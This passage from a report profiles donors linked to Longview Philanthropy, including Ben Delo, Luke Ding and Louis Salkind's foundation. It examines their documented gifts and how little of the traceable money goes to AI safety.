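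| 2025 | London Institute for Mathematical Sciences | The Ben Delo Fellowship | Not reported |
| February 2026 | Sheila Coates Foundation | Endowment for an autism charity he founded in 2020 | £25 million |
| March 2026 | London Institute for Mathematical Sciences | Endowment | £10 million, plus £10 million matched |
| September 2026 | Reform UK | Donation to a political party | £36 million |
| November 2026 | Commonwealth Aspiration Fund | Education, jobs and enterprise for young people | $10 million, plus $10 million matched |

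Delo gives partly personal reasons for supporting mathematics. In the Spectator article *Why I'm giving my money to maths*, he writes that "mathematics saved my life" when he was a teenager, because the maths class was the one place where the pursuit of truth was an advantage. In the same passage he mentions his diagnosis of Asperger's, a form of autism, which may also help explain his support for the autism charity. In another line from the article, quoted in Black Country Radio's *Ben Delo and Christopher Harborne* (2026), he says he wants to back "ideas that scale" and thinks truth should scale better than anything else. This sounds more like his old interest in getting the most from his money.

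The London Institute, where Delo is a trustee, does research in mathematics and theoretical physics. It wants to raise a £60 million endowment within a year. According to Civil Society's *Crypto tycoon commits £20m to another charity after recent large donation* (2026), the institute's income in 2024 was £907,000, so his first £10 million equals about eleven years of income at that level. If other donors match the second £10 million, the campaign will be halfway to its target. Delo said he wanted to start a movement to address Britain's "lacklustre and inconsistent approach to scientific funding".

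He also helps to fund the Free Speech Union and the Committee for Academic Freedom, which campaigns against restrictions on speech in universities. Titcomb does not give the amounts. Delo told him that he was "almost a reluctant philanthropist" on this issue, because the government ought to be defending free speech but the task had fallen to private donors. He hoped the problem would be solved so that he could turn to "other, more needy, areas". A strict effective altruist would ask why he does not fund those areas now. His answer seems to be that hardly anyone else will pay to defend free speech, which is close to MacAskill's argument for funding research on the long-term future.

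Delo's £36 million donation to Reform UK, the party led by Nigel Farage, was the largest single gift to a British political party on record when he announced it, according to *Crypto tycoon donates record £36m to Reform UK* (Lloyd, 2026). Delo said he wanted to ensure a "fair fight" at the next general election. Another cryptocurrency billionaire, Christopher Harborne, announced a gift of the same size that weekend. Geoghegan (2026), in *80% of Reform's funding comes from two crypto billionaires*, puts Delo's total for the party at £44 million, which implies about £8 million in other gifts.

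Delo has been interested in the Commonwealth since at least the King's College programme, and he told Titcomb that the organisation was "very important for the world". The new fund aims to raise $300 million for projects in the Commonwealth's 56 member states and will start work in 2027. Lake (2026), in *Ben Delo pledges $20 million to Commonwealth fund*, reports that Delo's two payments and the matching money would give the fund $30 million, a tenth of its target. Delo said that young people around the world increasingly face institutional barriers and economic uncertainty, and asked other philanthropists to join him.

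The sums in the table, excluding the gifts to Reform UK, total £35 million and $10 million, with another £10 million and $10 million to follow if others give. Accounts for the Ben Delo Foundation, which would show what else he has funded, are not readily available. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, lists his causes in a 2025 biography as maths education, neurodiversity, the Commonwealth, and people and groups that support rationalism and free thinking. Neither that biography nor the reports of his gifts since 2020 mention any money for AI safety or any statement by Delo on AI risk.

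## Other donors connected with Longview

Delo is better documented than anyone else publicly connected with Longview. Longview lists two philanthropists on its advisory board, Luke Ding and Louis Salkind, and an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum lists five individuals who help to pay Longview's running costs. Neither role necessarily involves giving to AI safety. Longview does not describe the two board members as clients, and money for running costs pays staff who also work on nuclear weapons and biological threats.

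### Luke Ding

Ding studied medicine at Oxford, then moved into finance. According to Founders Pledge's *Luke Ding*, he held senior management positions at NatWest and Merrill Lynch and became a senior partner at Brevan Howard, a fund management firm. He now works full time on his philanthropy, alongside his business interests.

Ding's largest gift of known size helped set up the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford on how to do the most good. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* puts his commitment at over £1 million, alongside over £2 million from Open Philanthropy and £1 million from another investor, Shamil Chandaria. Ding's money secured several academic posts, including one for MacAskill, who introduced Delo to Longview. Ding also gave 80,000 Hours between £400,000 and £1 million over several years up to 2019, the same bracket as Delo.

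Neither gift went directly to AI safety. Oxford said the institute's topics ranged from animal sentience and altruistic economics to donor collaboration and moral uncertainty. Ding's biography lists "safeguarding future generations" among the causes he has supported, which could well include AI safety, but it names no projects. His other causes are global health, the welfare of farmed animals and organisations that help people give. Giving What We Can's *Luke Ding* adds that he sponsored national deworming programmes in Burundi and Madagascar.

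Ding said of the Oxford gift that he had been trying for many years to work out how best to use his time and resources to help others. He expected the institute's research to make "a huge difference" to the good that he and people like him could do when choosing a career and deciding where to donate. The gift therefore partly paid for advice on his own giving, which anyone else could also read.

On the Forum, where he posts as LukeDing, he says he has supported effective altruism, including its longtermist organisations, since the early days. He recalls a strategic review in 2015 and 2016 that shifted the movement's emphasis towards careers and the long-term future. He agrees that existential risk is very important but thinks the movement should work on it "as well as rather than instead of giving".

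His reasons are practical. Many people he knows in influential jobs on existential risk came into the movement through Giving What We Can, and some of them worried that it now stressed existential risk too much. He also finds Giving What We Can a useful concrete example when he talks to very rich people. This is a good argument about recruitment but a weaker one about funding, because money given to one project can't also go to another. Ding acknowledges this in a more recent comment, writing that a big new movement-building project could probably find funding, but at least partly at the expense of existing projects.

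His comments also suggest that he has given far more than the public figures show. In 2023, after another Forum user estimated who had funded the movement's growth, Ding checked his records and found that he alone had given more than three times her total for all "other donors". He did not state the sum, and her estimate covered movement building, not AI safety.

In the same comment, he gave Longview as an example of a project with a budget of over $1 million a year that did not need Open Philanthropy's money. But that December, Open Philanthropy began paying much of Longview's running costs.

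Ding is also a trustee of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, so he has a role in two organisations that guide other people's donations. He seems to want such organisations to explain their decisions. In another comment, LukeDing asked a group of volunteer grantmakers whether they could publish more of their reasoning about their largest grants. Longview shares that kind of detail about its private funds with donors, but not with the public.

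### Louis Salkind and the Bright Horizon Foundation

Salkind has a doctorate in computer science from New York University and made his career at D. E. Shaw, an investment firm. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Louis Salkind*, he was at different times a managing director and vice chairman there. He is now president of his family's Bright Horizon Foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *Bright Horizon Foundation* dates the foundation to 2000 and criticises it for having no website and publishing little about how it chooses grants.

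Its tax filings are more useful, because American private foundations have to disclose each grant they make. OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Bright Horizon Foundation C/O Vicky Dionne Kb Financial* (2026) compiles the filings for 2020 and for 2022 to 2024, but has none for 2021. In those four years the foundation made 34 grants worth $30.7 million. None of the recipients is an AI safety group, and none of the stated purposes mentions AI. Sorting the recipients by their main work gives roughly this picture:

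| Where the money went | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity Charitable | $20.1 million | 65% |
| Nuclear weapons and arms control | $3.4 million | 11% |
| Conservation | $2.8 million | 9% |
| Health and medical aid | $2.2 million | 7% |
| Poverty, human rights, peace and other causes | $2.3 million | 7% |

Most of the money went to Fidelity Charitable (the first row), which runs donor-advised funds. The Bright Horizon Foundation has to report what it pays into such a fund, but not what the fund then pays out, so it is impossible to say where this money ended up. Its *Form 990-PF* for 2024 confirms that the foundation paid into a donor-advised fund over which it, or someone closely connected with it, had advisory privileges. This was presumably the Fidelity money. Anywhere from none to all of the $20.1 million could have gone to AI safety.

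The filings have also become less informative. The Bright Horizon Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2022 lists 18 direct grants worth about $6.4 million. In 2024 the foundation made only two direct grants, totaling $65,000, and gave the other $6.25 million to Fidelity.

The foundation had assets of $258.7 million at the end of 2024, after Salkind added about $7.2 million during the year. Private foundations must pay out roughly 5% of their investments annually, and this one still had to distribute about $10.7 million by the end of 2025. If it sends that money to Fidelity as well, the next filing will show little about his priorities.

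Salkind's direct grants match Longview's work on nuclear weapons much better than its work on AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats, received $2 million, and the Ploughshares Fund, which supports efforts to prevent the spread and use of nuclear weapons, received $1 million. Longview is not listed as a recipient. The causes overlap somewhat, and Longview Philanthropy's *Community* describes an October 2025 nuclear summit for philanthropists that discussed how AI is changing nuclear risk. But many people who support arms control have no interest in AI safety. Salkind's public biographies do not explain his choices, and the purposes given in the tax filings only describe what each charity does.

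### The funders of Longview's running costs

The Forum's entry *Longview Philanthropy* names Justin Rockefeller, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah and Rafael Albert as funders of the group's operations but gives no amounts.

Money for running costs can still lead to AI safety grants. Suppose someone pays $200,000 for an adviser's salary, and the adviser persuades a client to give AI safety $2 million that would otherwise have gone to a museum. The funder deserves some credit for the $2 million. If the client would have made the gift anyway, the $200,000 achieved much less. Either way, the funder did not choose the project and may not have known about it. It would therefore be wrong to count these five as AI safety donors on this evidence, though their money may have helped the field.

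Rockefeller has the closest tie to Longview. He helps fund its American charity and, according to Longview Philanthropy, is one of the charity's three directors, so he shares legal responsibility for running it. Civic Intelligence's *Justin Rockefeller*, a profile built from tax filings, lists someone of that name as a trustee of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and chairman of The Impact Society. This is probably the same man, though Civic Intelligence matches people by name alone and warns that it may combine different people. Even if he is a trustee, the fund's grants are not his personal gifts.

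The Forum's entry lists Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Govindaiah and Albert by name only, without connecting any of them with a particular AI safety project.

### The three pledges and the unnamed donors

Three donors signed the Giving Pledge after an introduction from Longview, which does not name them. Delo was already working with Longview when he signed, but that alone does not show he is one of the three. Taryn Jensen, who manages relationships with the pledge's signatories, is the third member of Longview's advisory board.

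These three may matter more to AI safety than anyone Longview names. Half of a $1 billion fortune is $500 million, about ten times what Longview reported directing to all causes in 2025. But the pledge does not commit signatories to any cause, so one who met Longview's staff could still leave everything to a hospital.

Most of the people Longview meets are similarly anonymous. In September 2024, Longview and the Astralis Foundation held a retreat on AI safety in Stockholm for 25 Nordic philanthropists. They watched demonstrations of deepfakes and bioweapon design that the organisers had previously shown only to heads of state. Longview does not list the guests or report whether they gave anything afterwards. By comparison, only seven people are named here as board members or funders of running costs. Donors who accept publicity may well support different projects from those who avoid it.

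### Careers, fortunes and inheritance

Kit Harris, a former Longview employee, is the best example of earning to give among people connected with Longview. He took a first in mathematics at Oxford and became a credit derivatives trader at J.P. Morgan. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Kit Harris*, he gave most of his income to high-impact charities while he worked there. 80,000 Hours lists a gift of between £50,000 and £100,000 from him in 2017. His biographies do not explicitly state that he became a trader in order to donate, but giving away most of his income suggests that he planned to.

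Harris then led investigations into AI and biosecurity grants at Longview. He now works on the policy staff of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, according to METR's biography, *Kit Harris*. The biographies do not mention any donations by him to AI safety. He may have influenced the field more by helping to direct other people's money than he could have by donating his own.

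Delo worked for the same bank, but he left to start a company and grew rich before he found the movement. He gave 80,000 Hours at least four times as much as Harris did in 2017. But even if he gave £1 million, the top of his bracket, that was only about 0.1% of the paper value of his BitMEX stake, and Harris gave far more in proportion to his means.

Ding is harder to classify. In the Oxford announcement he said that switching from medicine to investing "allowed me to become a philanthropist". He could mean that he left medicine to earn money to give away, or that he was able to give once he was rich. The first reading is possible, since he had been asking for years how best to help others, but he does not say so.

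Earning to give does not seem to fit Salkind. He set up his foundation in 2000, roughly a decade before effective altruists began recommending it, and there is no sign that he went into finance in order to donate. Rockefeller's name suggests that he inherited his money, as does his apparent role at the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a charity founded by the grandsons of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller. If he did, earning to give fits him even less. The Forum's entry does not explain how the Crowleys, Govindaiah or Albert got their money, so it does not show whether they earned to give.

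These differences affect how much credit Longview and the wider movement can take. If someone becomes a trader because effective altruists recommended it, the movement helped create the money as well as direct it. Salkind already had a fortune and a foundation 18 years before Longview existed, so Longview could at most change where his money went. His direct grants since 2020 show no move towards AI safety.
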